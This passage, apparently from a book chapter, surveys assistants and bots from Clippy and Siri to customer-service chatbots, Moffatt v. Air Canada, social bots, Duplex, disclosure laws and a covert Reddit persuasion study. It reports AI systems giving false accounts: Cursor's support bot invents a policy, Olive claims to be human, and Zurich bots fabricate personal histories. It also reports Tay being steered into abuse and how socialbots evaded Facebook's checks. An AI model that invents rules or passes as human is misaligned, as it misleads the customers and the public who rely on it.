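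Sinofsky's team at Microsoft Office still had users who could not find their way around the software. Customers wrote in to request features that Office already had. In most workplaces, people got help from a colleague who knew the programs well, so the team tried to build similar help into Office 97. The Office Assistant was an animated character that was meant to answer questions in ordinary English and notice when someone was struggling. The default character was a paperclip named Clippit, better known as Clippy. In meetings, Bill Gates called the character a clown.

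The Assistant became notorious for offering, uninvited, to help write a letter when someone typed "Dear" and a name in Word and pressed return. Anyone who accepted got a complicated series of options that mostly went unused. Sinofsky calls this "really the mistake".

Eric Horvitz, whose group at Microsoft Research had supplied some of the technology, blamed the character's failure on the way Office decided when to interrupt. *Lumiere Project* describes a prototype that used recent actions and the state of the program to estimate the probability that a user wanted help. It offered help only when that probability exceeded a threshold, which the user could change with a slider marked "bother me less" and "bother me more". If the user ignored the offer, its small window displayed an apology and disappeared. Office 97 used Horvitz's method to answer questions, but used simpler fixed rules to decide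 when the character appeared. Sinofsky disputes this account. He thinks the artificial intelligence of the time could not cope with so many commands, and that the researchers shared the blame.

Both may be right, because a threshold is only as good as the estimate behind it. Horvitz later responded to the wider debate by combining automation with direct manipulation in a program for scheduling meetings. His approach weighs the value of a correct action against the cost of a wrong one. In a simple version, suppose acting correctly saves *B* minutes, acting wrongly wastes *C*, and doing nothing costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the program should act only when

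*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If an automatic letter template saves one minute for each user who wants it and delays everyone else by nine seconds, it is worth offering when about 13 per cent of users want it. If the delay is nine minutes, the figure is 90 per cent. The calculation leaves out how irritating the fifth unwanted offer is compared with the first.

In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass observed that Clippy kept offering help with letters however often a user had refused, and never learned anyone's name or preferences. He blamed much of the hatred of Clippy on the repeated offers. The research that inspired the character also explains why it failed, because people who respond to a program socially will resent its bad manners as they would a person's.

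In 1998, Microsoft asked Nass to show that Clippy could be improved. He made it ask users whether its advice had helped. If a user answered no, Clippy said it was angry, opened a complaint to Microsoft, and urged the user to make the complaint tougher. All 25 people who tried this version loved it. Its advice was no better, though, so the test shows how easily a program can gain sympathy without becoming more useful.

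Clippy's face may also have done some harm. Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* describes a study in which people enjoyed a computer game less, and felt less in control, when a humanlike character helped them than when a faceless program did. *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz's Stanford thesis, found that a helper's appearance, its behaviour and even what people called it could affect how they responded. Microsoft retired the paperclip in 2007.

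### From CALO to Siri

The next well-known assistants kept some personality but usually waited until someone called them. Siri came out of CALO, a project led by the research institute SRI International and funded from 2003 by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The name stood for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". CALO was supposed to help office workers with email, meetings and documents, and to "learn from its experience, as well as by being advised", according to a description quoted in MacRumors' *Siri Acquisition Brings Apple Much Closer to the 'Knowledge Navigator' Concept* (2010). Maes had much the same aim for her mail agent.

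SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007, which released an iPhone app in February 2010. Users could ask for a restaurant or a taxi, and the app passed the details to online booking services. Apple bought the company that April and built Siri into the iPhone 4S, which it announced in October 2011. According to Fortune's *Intelligent assistant deja vu* (2011), reporters who had covered Apple for years immediately thought of the bow-tied butler in the Knowledge Navigator film. The article called the film one of Apple's most embarrassing episodes. Amazon followed in November 2014 with Alexa, which spoke through a loudspeaker called the Echo and had no face or screen.

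In 1997, Shneiderman and Maes both doubted that speech would become a common way to use computers. Shneiderman cited evidence that speaking a command takes up working memory people need for the task, and Maes found that speech systems often failed to understand her accent. That same year, Dragon released software that could take dictation without pauses between words. Later systems learned from far more recordings, and phones could send speech to powerful computers elsewhere. Shneiderman had made an exception for people whose hands or eyes were busy, as they often are when people use Siri in a car or Alexa in a kitchen.

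Smart speakers listened continuously for a wake word such as "Alexa". Sometimes a speaker detected one by mistake and sent part of a private conversation to the company. In 2019 news organisations revealed that Amazon and Apple had people listening to some recordings to check how well the systems worked. Apple suspended the practice and then asked users' permission, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

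### One spoken request

For most of the 2010s, Siri and Alexa followed roughly the same steps to handle a request such as "Book a table for two tomorrow night."

The speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. It looks for the words *W* with the highest value of

P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term is the probability of this sound if the person said those words, and the second is how likely the words are in the first place. "Table for two" and "table for too" sound the same, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is higher for "table for two" because people very rarely say "table for too".

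A second program then chooses an intent, meaning one of the tasks its developers have prepared. They have given it sample requests such as "reserve a table" and "get me a restaurant", and from these it learns to recognise similar ones. Here it chooses the restaurant-booking intent. Each intent has slots, the details the assistant needs to carry it out, and another step fills them from the text:

| Slot | Words | Value |
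|---|---|---|
| Number of people | "two" | 2 |
| Date | "tomorrow" | the next day's date |
| Time | "night" | too vague |
| Restaurant | (none) | missing |

The assistant asks for any missing details and keeps the intent open so that it can interpret "half past seven" as the booking time. When every slot is filled, it sends the values to a booking service. It then puts the service's answer into a prepared sentence, such as "I've booked a table for 2 at 7:30", and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The prepared sentence resembles ELIZA's templates, except that it reports an actual booking.

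### Why the old design could do only prepared tasks

The assistant could not book anything unless its developers had created an intent for booking. Without one, it might search the web or say that it could not help. Even when the right intent existed, an unexpected phrasing could trigger the wrong one. A request to move dinner back an hour and tell the other guests combined two tasks, the second of which depended on the result of the first. Developers had to prepare for each such combination separately, and there were far too many to cover them all.

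Mistakes also added up across the steps of a request. If speech recognition, intent detection, slot filling and the final action each succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, the whole request would succeed about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

Amazon tried to cover more tasks by letting outside developers write "skills" for Alexa, and by 2019 they had written more than 100,000. But users often had to remember a skill's name and say it in the request. Shneiderman had wanted people to see all the possibilities on the screen, which a loudspeaker can't display. Most users kept to a few reliable requests, such as music, timers and the weather.

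In some ways this was a step back from Maes's mail agent, which learned habits from its own user without waiting for a programmer. But Siri and Alexa were useful to millions of people from the first day, with no training period. In 2018, Google took a single prepared task further when it demonstrated Duplex, a program that phoned restaurants and spoke to the staff.

### Rebuilding on language models

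By late 2026 both Apple and Amazon had rebuilt their assistants on large language models. The model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a calendar or a booking service. It chooses a tool, supplies the details the tool needs, and uses the result to choose the next step. This lets it move a dinner and then write to the guests with the new time, even if no developer planned for that combination.

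With a language model, developers no longer have to anticipate every way of phrasing a request. The assistant still has to fill slots, because a booking service needs a date and a number of people. Someone also still has to build each connection to the outside world, since a language model can't turn off a lamp without one.

Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of Alexa, in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later. It uses several models, including Amazon's own and Anthropic's Claude, along with groups of tools that Amazon calls "experts" for tasks such as controlling smart home devices or making reservations.

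Apple took longer to update Siri. In June 2024 it promised a version that could use information from a person's messages and take actions inside apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the release. According to Bloomberg, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later told staff that the company had first tried to keep the old system for existing commands and add a language model for the rest. The combination did not work well enough, so Apple replaced the whole system. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's next generation of models, including those behind the new Siri.

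The old assistants tended to fail in obvious ways, by apologising or playing the wrong song. A language model can misunderstand a request and still give a sensible description of what it has done, so a user who asks it to invite guests may not notice a mistake until they arrive at the wrong time. Maes's separate thresholds would be useful here. An assistant can safely guess which song someone means, but it should show the user a message before sending it, because the user can't take it back once someone has read it.

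## Customer-service bots

A customer-service bot answers the public on behalf of a company, so a wrong answer can cost a customer money and leave the company responsible. Companies began putting these bots on their websites in the early 2000s. Many bots online at that time ran on free software from ALICE, a chatbot that the American computer scientist Richard Wallace started in 1995.

### ALICE and its markup language

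ALICE matched patterns much as ELIZA did, but it had about 41,000 rules, compared with about 200 for ELIZA, according to Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* More than 500 volunteers helped develop it, and it won the Loebner contest's prize for the most human program in 2000 and 2001.

Wallace called each rule a category and wrote the categories in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which uses tags in angle brackets as web pages do. A shop could write these two:

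```
<category>
<pattern>WHAT IS YOUR RETURN POLICY</pattern>
<template>You can return goods for 30 days.</template>
</category>

<category>
<pattern>DO YOU KNOW WHAT * IS</pattern>
<template><srai>WHAT IS <star/></srai></template>
</category>
```

If a customer types "What is your return policy?", the program matches the first pattern and prints its template. In the second category, the asterisk matches any words, and the "srai" tag sends a rewritten sentence back to be matched again. "Do you know what your return policy is?" therefore becomes "What is your return policy", which the first category answers. Wallace used the same device to treat "howdy" and "hola" as "hello" and to correct common misspellings. A bot's author can write each answer once and link any number of phrasings to it.

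Two categories that redirect to each other will loop forever. This may have happened to Librarian, a bot that the librarian Hendricks (2004) tried in *World of Bots*. When he asked it what "full text" meant, it replied "Too much recursion in aiml." When he asked how to find a book, it replied that a book should not be judged by its cover. He had more luck with Cosmo, a bot at the National Library of Medicine in the United States, which gave him three links about opening hours. When he asked it for the bathroom, it replied that its job was to answer questions about the library.

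Wallace thought his main advance on ELIZA was knowing what people would ask. ALICE was on the web, so he could collect their questions and rank them. He found roughly the pattern known as Zipf's law, in which the *n*th most common item turns up about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. If there are 10,000 different questions, the share that the top *m* answers will cover is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

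Ten answers cover 30 per cent of what people ask, 100 cover 53 per cent and 1,000 cover 76 per cent. Covering the rest takes another 9,000. ALICE logged every sentence it could not fully match, and the person in charge of it, the "botmaster", wrote replies to the most common ones first.

A company's customers ask the same things over and over, so a bot with a few hundred good answers could save its staff a lot of work. But each answer added after that saves less, because the remaining questions are rare and all different.

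### SmarterChild, Anna and Jenn

In 2001 the company ActiveBuddy put SmarterChild on AOL Instant Messenger, a chat program in which users kept a "buddy list" of friends. People added the bot to their list and asked it about the weather or film times, or just chatted. In *BotMania Continues!*, the blogger Dash (2001) counted fifteen bots on his own list that August. ActiveBuddy hoped to make money by building bots for brands. One of these bots, GooglyMinotaur, promoted a Radiohead album.

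The furniture retailer IKEA introduced a bot called Anna on its website in March 2005. According to Rousselet's *The rise of the machines*, Anna could direct visitors to more than 120,000 products, and some visitors insulted it in its early days. Pereira and colleagues report that IKEA's site used Elbot, an ALICE-type program that also competed in chatbot contests.

Alaska Airlines followed in February 2008 with Jenn, the first virtual assistant at an American airline. Its site had lacked a search function for years, mainly because search did not work well, according to Travel Weekly's *Jenn, Alaska Air's new IT girl, offers virtual service with a smile*. The airline also wanted "to deflect calls going into the call center", one of its managers said in Speech Technology's *Speech Takes Airline to New Heights*. Next IT, of Spokane, Washington, supplied the software. In its launch notice, Alaska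 Airlines said Jenn would also answer questions about its pets and favourite foods, to reveal its personality.

In its first year, Jenn received more than 3.4 million questions, mostly about baggage, tickets and frequent-flyer miles, in nearly 1.5 million chats, according to InsideFlyer's *Jenn, Alaska's Virtual Assistant* (2009). That is an average of a little over two questions per chat. Customers may have stopped so soon because they had their answer or because they realized they wouldn't get one.

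In 2012 Next IT told GeekWire that it had helped companies cut calls to their support centres by as much as 29 per cent. Fewer calls save money, but calls also fall when customers give up without getting an answer. Suppose that a call costs a company $6 and a chat with its bot costs 10 cents. Of 100 customers who start with the bot, 60 get the right answer, 30 go on to phone and 10 give up. The company spends 100 × $0.10 + 30 × $6 = $190 instead of $600. If the bot gets worse, so that only 40 customers get the right answer, 30 still phone and 30 give up, the company still spends $190 and can still report 70 fewer calls.

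It would have to count the problems the bot solved to notice the difference. Asking customers if they were satisfied would help only partly, since people can dislike a correct answer and be happy with a wrong one until they act on it.

### The messaging bots of 2016

In April 2016 Facebook let any company build a bot for Messenger, its chat app, which had about 900 million users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued that nobody wanted to phone a business or install a separate app for each one. Microsoft was making a similar case for bots. The idea resembled ActiveBuddy's, but far more people now carried a messaging app, and new tools let small developers use the intent-and-slot design of Siri and Alexa. A year later Facebook counted 100,000 bots on Messenger.

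Most of these bots were a disappointment. Like Siri and Alexa, they were limited to prepared tasks, and customers facing an empty text box could not tell what those were. Someone buying flowers on a website could see the bouquets and click on one, which was usually quicker than describing it to a bot. In February 2017 The Information, a technology news site, reported that bots on Messenger had failed to handle about 70 per cent of requests without human help. Many developers gave up on typed sentences and offered menus of buttons, which worked better but left little reason for a conversation. Facebook's own assistant, M, relied on paid workers for the tasks its software could not manage. It never had more than a few thousand users, and Facebook closed it in January 2018.

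### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The bot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, which said the airline would not consider requests after the trip.

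Moffatt paid full price for a flight each way and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, mostly online. This account follows the tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

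The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page and that its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, protected it.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the Air Canada case, wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his, though they are often attributed to the airline. He wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a bot's reply. The airline's argument would have been strange even if an employee had given the advice, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

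Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The linked page might have defeated the claim by making that reliance unreasonable, but Rivers found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

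An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Rivers used that figure and added the charges and taxes. In Canadian dollars, the sums come to:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 794.98 | 845.38 |
| Reduced fare | 380.00 | 380.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 |
| Tax | 22.11 | 58.13 |
| Reduced price | 464.23 | 505.25 |
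| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 |

The differences add up to $670.88, but Rivers awarded $650.88 because he put the first reduced price $10 too high, at $474.23, and Moffatt's total payment $10 too low, at $1,630.36. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

### How far the decision reaches

The decision does not bind any court. The legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) saw it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because although Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its bot worked, Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot was probably giving an answer that somebody had prepared.

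Rivers also did not decide whether a company can protect itself with a clause telling customers not to rely on its bot. Air Canada described its tariff but never supplied the text, so the defence failed for lack of evidence. A company that submitted such a clause as evidence might do better, although it would be in an awkward position if it had also invited customers to ask the bot for advice.

There are also limits on when a customer can legally rely on what a chatbot says. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He would probably not have persuaded a court that he reasonably believed the offer was real.

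Later decisions about customer-service bots are hard to find, perhaps because most disputes are too small to be worth a lawsuit. A German case from the same month as Moffatt's had a broadly similar outcome, though it involved no conversation. A court in Kiel held a business-information service responsible after its software wrongly published that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets.

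### Bots that make up the answer

Air Canada could correct its bot by changing a reply, but a bot built on a large language model generates its replies, which can include rules that nobody wrote.

In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed the company, and "Sam" replied that a new security policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Programmers who often work on several machines complained online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, refunded the user and blamed the logouts on a technical change. He said the company would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

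The made-up policy was persuasive because it explained exactly what users had seen and sounded like something a software company might do. A customer who checked Cursor's site would have found nothing that contradicted it.

Olive, the assistant that answers customers' phone calls at any hour for the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, caused a smaller embarrassment in early 2026. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), it gave shoppers personal details, including some about its "mother", when they wanted help with groceries. Perishable News' *Supermarket Giant Reins in AI Assistant Claiming to be Human* (2026) reports that it also claimed to be human, and that Woolworths restrained it after customers complained. Eighteen years earlier, Jenn had chatted about its pets, which the airline advertised as a feature. But Jenn was answering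 people who asked, on a page that introduced it as a virtual assistant, whereas Olive brought up its family during routine calls, when callers could not see what they were talking to.

### Klarna's figures

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, published unusually detailed results for a new assistant built with OpenAI. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* also reports the company's claims that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents' satisfaction scores, that repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40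 million.

The $40 million is an estimate of savings, equal to about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the bot solved people's problems, although customers who gave up would not write again either. The bot matched the staff's satisfaction scores, but the staff presumably got the harder third of the questions, so the bot could still be worse than they were at any given question.

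In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He now wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people worked from home and logged in as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped that these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through other firms.

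Klarna kept using the bot after what many reports called a reversal. The bot was still handling about two-thirds of inquiries, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*, and the company had mainly changed its view of the remaining third. By early 2026, Klarna said the bot did the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. It is unclear how many support jobs the bot replaced. Finextra reports that Klarna's staff had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, but that figure covers the whole company and would not include agents employed by other firms.

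Ingka Group, IKEA's largest retailer, launched the bot Billie in 2021 to answer routine questions about orders and deliveries. The company retrained thousands of call-centre workers, and Ingka Group's *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* describes 8,500 employees who sell and give design advice remotely with Billie's support. These employees deserve much of the credit for the $1.5 billion business that Montco Today's *IKEA's AI Bet Paid Off, and Nobody Lost Their Job* (2026) attributes to the $15 million chatbot.

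### Call-centre jobs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. The decline so far is much smaller. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, and in no other quarter since 2009.

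The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread. That timing is weak evidence, since companies also cut staff for other reasons, but Revelio's comparison with other office work is more useful. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office employment, but after ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing. Something specific to call centres must have changed, and chatbots are the obvious candidate.

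Industry figures from the Philippines, one of the main suppliers of call-centre work, show the opposite trend. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites growth of about 60,000 workers in contact centres and related business services in 2025, up 3.7 per cent to 1.68 million. He warns that these totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

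Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and a country can gain jobs while the world loses them if companies move the remaining work there because it is cheaper. AI may even help companies move that work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software reduces language barriers.

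Software can also help human agents instead of answering customers itself. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. At that rate, a centre with 115 workers would need only 100 to handle the same number of problems. It would keep all 115 only if lower prices brought in enough new business.

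People who leave call centres do not usually move to better jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less. Punongbayan is more worried about people who have not yet started. New recruits have traditionally learned the job on simple questions, which companies give to bots first, and he wants firms to pay for apprenticeships to replace that training.

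## Social media bots and the duty to disclose

Olive's callers knew they had rung a supermarket, even if they could not tell what was answering. On a social network, readers may not know who runs an account or whether a person writes its posts. Many Usenet readers suspected that Serdar Argic was a program, but they mostly wanted the flood of posts to stop. Social bots raised a different concern because an account that behaves like an ordinary member can gain friends and influence without annoying anyone.

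### How a social bot passes for a person

A social bot consists of an account and the software that operates it. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 social bots on Facebook for eight weeks to find out how many people would befriend one (*The Socialbot Network*, 2011).

The researchers gave 49 bots male profiles and 53 bots female profiles, using photographs from a website where strangers rated each other's looks. Each bot occasionally posted a random quotation. The bots befriended one another first, because people are warier of an account with no friends. Each then sent 25 friend requests a day, few enough to avoid triggering Facebook's CAPTCHAs.

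The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 people picked at random, and 19.3 per cent accepted. Female profiles were accepted somewhat more often than male ones. The bots then dropped their friendships with each other and spent six weeks sending requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted. Of these, 54.6 per cent accepted, and the rate rose as high as 80 per cent when the bot and the person had many friends in common.

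Each new friendship also exposed private information. The share of new friends whose email addresses the bots could see rose from 2.4 per cent before the experiment to 71.8 per cent afterwards.

Facebook blocked only 20 of the bots, apparently because users had reported them as spam. In a pilot study by Boshmaf and colleagues, Facebook had blocked 93 per cent of 15 accounts that posted no quotations and did not befriend each other. So posting quotations and befriending each other made the bots much less likely to be blocked. But accepting a friend request takes one click, and the experiment did not test whether people would believe anything a bot told them.

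By 2015, according to Ferrara and colleagues, some Twitter bots had busy and quiet periods each day, as a person would. They picked keywords out of a popular discussion and searched the web for something relevant to add. They also followed well-known people or sent them questions to get noticed. Simpler bots, which followed accounts blindly, were easier to catch. A team at Texas A&M University set up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish and found that thousands of their followers were bots.

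### Did bots distort politics?

Ferrara and colleagues worried most that bots could make a claim look popular whether or not it was true. Before the 2010 American midterm elections, social bots supported some candidates and smeared others with thousands of tweets that linked to fake news. Bots also faked a lively discussion about a technology company called Cynk. Automatic trading programs detected the discussion and bought the shares, and the company's value rose 200-fold to $5 billion before trading stopped.

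The Cynk case shows that fake popularity can have real effects, though in that case the bots fooled other programs. The election cases show that people tried to influence voters with bots, but not that they succeeded. In a 2023 study, Gregory Eady and colleagues looked for such an effect in the 2016 US election by comparing Americans' survey answers with the posts in their Twitter feeds. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, the office of paid posters in St Petersburg. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

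Kazemi argued that the scare about bots went beyond the evidence. Much of the press coverage relied on Hamilton 68, a website launched in 2017 that listed topics popular among 600 Twitter accounts said to be linked to Russian influence. Its maker, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, did not publish the list of accounts. The list included openly Russian state accounts, pro-Russian users, and accounts that spread the messages of either. At least half of the top ten topics were usually popular on English-language Twitter as a whole, but journalists still reported that "Russian bots" were pushing them. In April 2018 the Alliance's communications director called such headlines "inherently inaccurate" and said bots were only a small part of what the Alliance monitored.

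Programs that detect bots can also produce alarming figures. One of the first that the public could use, *Bot or Not?*, appeared in 2014. Its makers trained it on 15,000 examples each of bots and people, and it looked at features such as an account's friends, the timing of its posts and its choice of words. Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when bots are rare. If a share *p* of accounts are bots, and the detector catches a share *s* of the bots but also flags a share *f* of the people, then the share of flagged accounts that belong to people is

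(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*)

Suppose that 5 per cent of accounts are bots, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of bots and 10 per cent of people. Out of 1,000 accounts, it flags 45 bots and 95 people, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people. A journalist who counted the flagged accounts would report that 14 per cent of accounts are bots, instead of 5 per cent.

An Oregon newspaper, Willamette Week, used a similar tool to report that 63 per cent of Governor Kate Brown's Twitter followers were fake. Kazemi tried the tool on the newspaper's own account and got 42 per cent. He pointed out that sellers of fake followers make these accounts follow local politicians and newspapers to look more plausible, so a politician can attract them without doing anything. The mayor of Portland nevertheless cited the article in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate.

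Kazemi concluded that bots were "drops of water in the ocean" of social media. His examples show that in 2018 nobody could say with much confidence how many social bots there were, let alone what effect they had. But they don't quite establish his conclusion, since unreliable counts can be too low as well as too high.

### Tay

Users can also influence a bot. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked on Twitter in the style of a young American and learned from its conversations. Microsoft labelled it as an AI in its profile. Some users found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and organised to send it abusive messages. Tay began praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after its release.

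Microsoft apologised for Tay and blamed a coordinated attack, but it had also released a bot that strangers could teach without effective limits on what it learned. Labelling Tay as a bot would not have prevented this, because the people who steered it already knew it was a program and enjoyed steering it for that reason.

### Google Duplex

The case for labels became much clearer two years later, with a telephone bot. On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, a program that could phone businesses to make bookings. In one, Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" while arranging a haircut with a salon employee who seemed unaware that the caller was a machine. The audience laughed and applauded.

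The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" because Google had added hesitations to a voice that did not identify itself as a bot. Google's engineers used the hesitations to make the speech sound more natural and to cover short delays while the program computed its reply. But the employee would still take them as signs of a person thinking.

The employee has a practical reason to know that the caller is a bot, because although a booking from a bot is as good as any other, the bot may fail. Someone who knows the caller is a program can speak more simply, check the details twice, or decide not to spend time on the call. Unlike the customer, the employee has not chosen to use Duplex.

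Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. When journalists tried the system that June, it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said that it was recording the call. Google also used human callers, which made accurate disclosure harder. In 2019 the company told The New York Times that people started about 25 per cent of the calls and stepped in during about 15 per cent of the rest. On those figures, a person took part in about 36 of every 100 calls (25 + 0.15 × 75).

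### What the law now requires

California passed the first American law on bot disclosure in September 2018. Three laws now cover different kinds of bot:

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must disclose | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot act | People who use a bot online to deceive Californians in order to make a sale or influence a vote | That it is a bot | 1 July 2019 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was | 1 January 2026 |
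| Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That people are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The 2018 act is narrow. It applies only if someone intends to mislead people about the bot's identity and deceive them about the content of its messages, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. It would not have covered Jill Watson, which was used for neither purpose. It also does not clearly cover phone calls like those from Duplex, because it concerns bots that communicate online. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, automatic, so a cyborg account might not qualify.

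There were reasons to keep the law narrow. An early draft would have made platforms investigate reports of unlabelled bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people wrongly reported as bots might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. This risk was serious because detectors often flag real people.

The companion law, passed in 2025, covers programs that people use for friendship or romance, but not bots that only provide customer service. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must tell the child that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Anyone harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue it for at least $1,000 per violation.

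The European rule is much broader, because it applies whatever the bot is for and whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems, must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page makes an exception where this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission published guidelines on the rule in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under these guidelines notice must come by the first interaction at the latest, and the rule covers AI companions and robotic pets but not systems that merely recommend things.

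Deployers, who use an AI system, whether or not it is their own, have separate duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that they must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control.

The EU postponed some parts of the AI Act in July 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, but the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August as planned. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Feleppa's *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*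 (2026) reports that breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million.

### The Reddit experiment

In late 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers did not tell its members or moderators what they were doing.

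According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply, and the software usually waited at least ten minutes before posting it. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the replies could suit them.

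These personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, and replies written without personal details won one 17 per cent of the time. A third version, trained to match the forum's style, managed 9 per cent, and human replies about 3 per cent. The researchers reported that no user had raised concerns that an AI might be writing the comments.

Some of the bots invented personal histories to support their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male victim of statutory rape and another that argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". The researchers also falsely told the model that the users had consented, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

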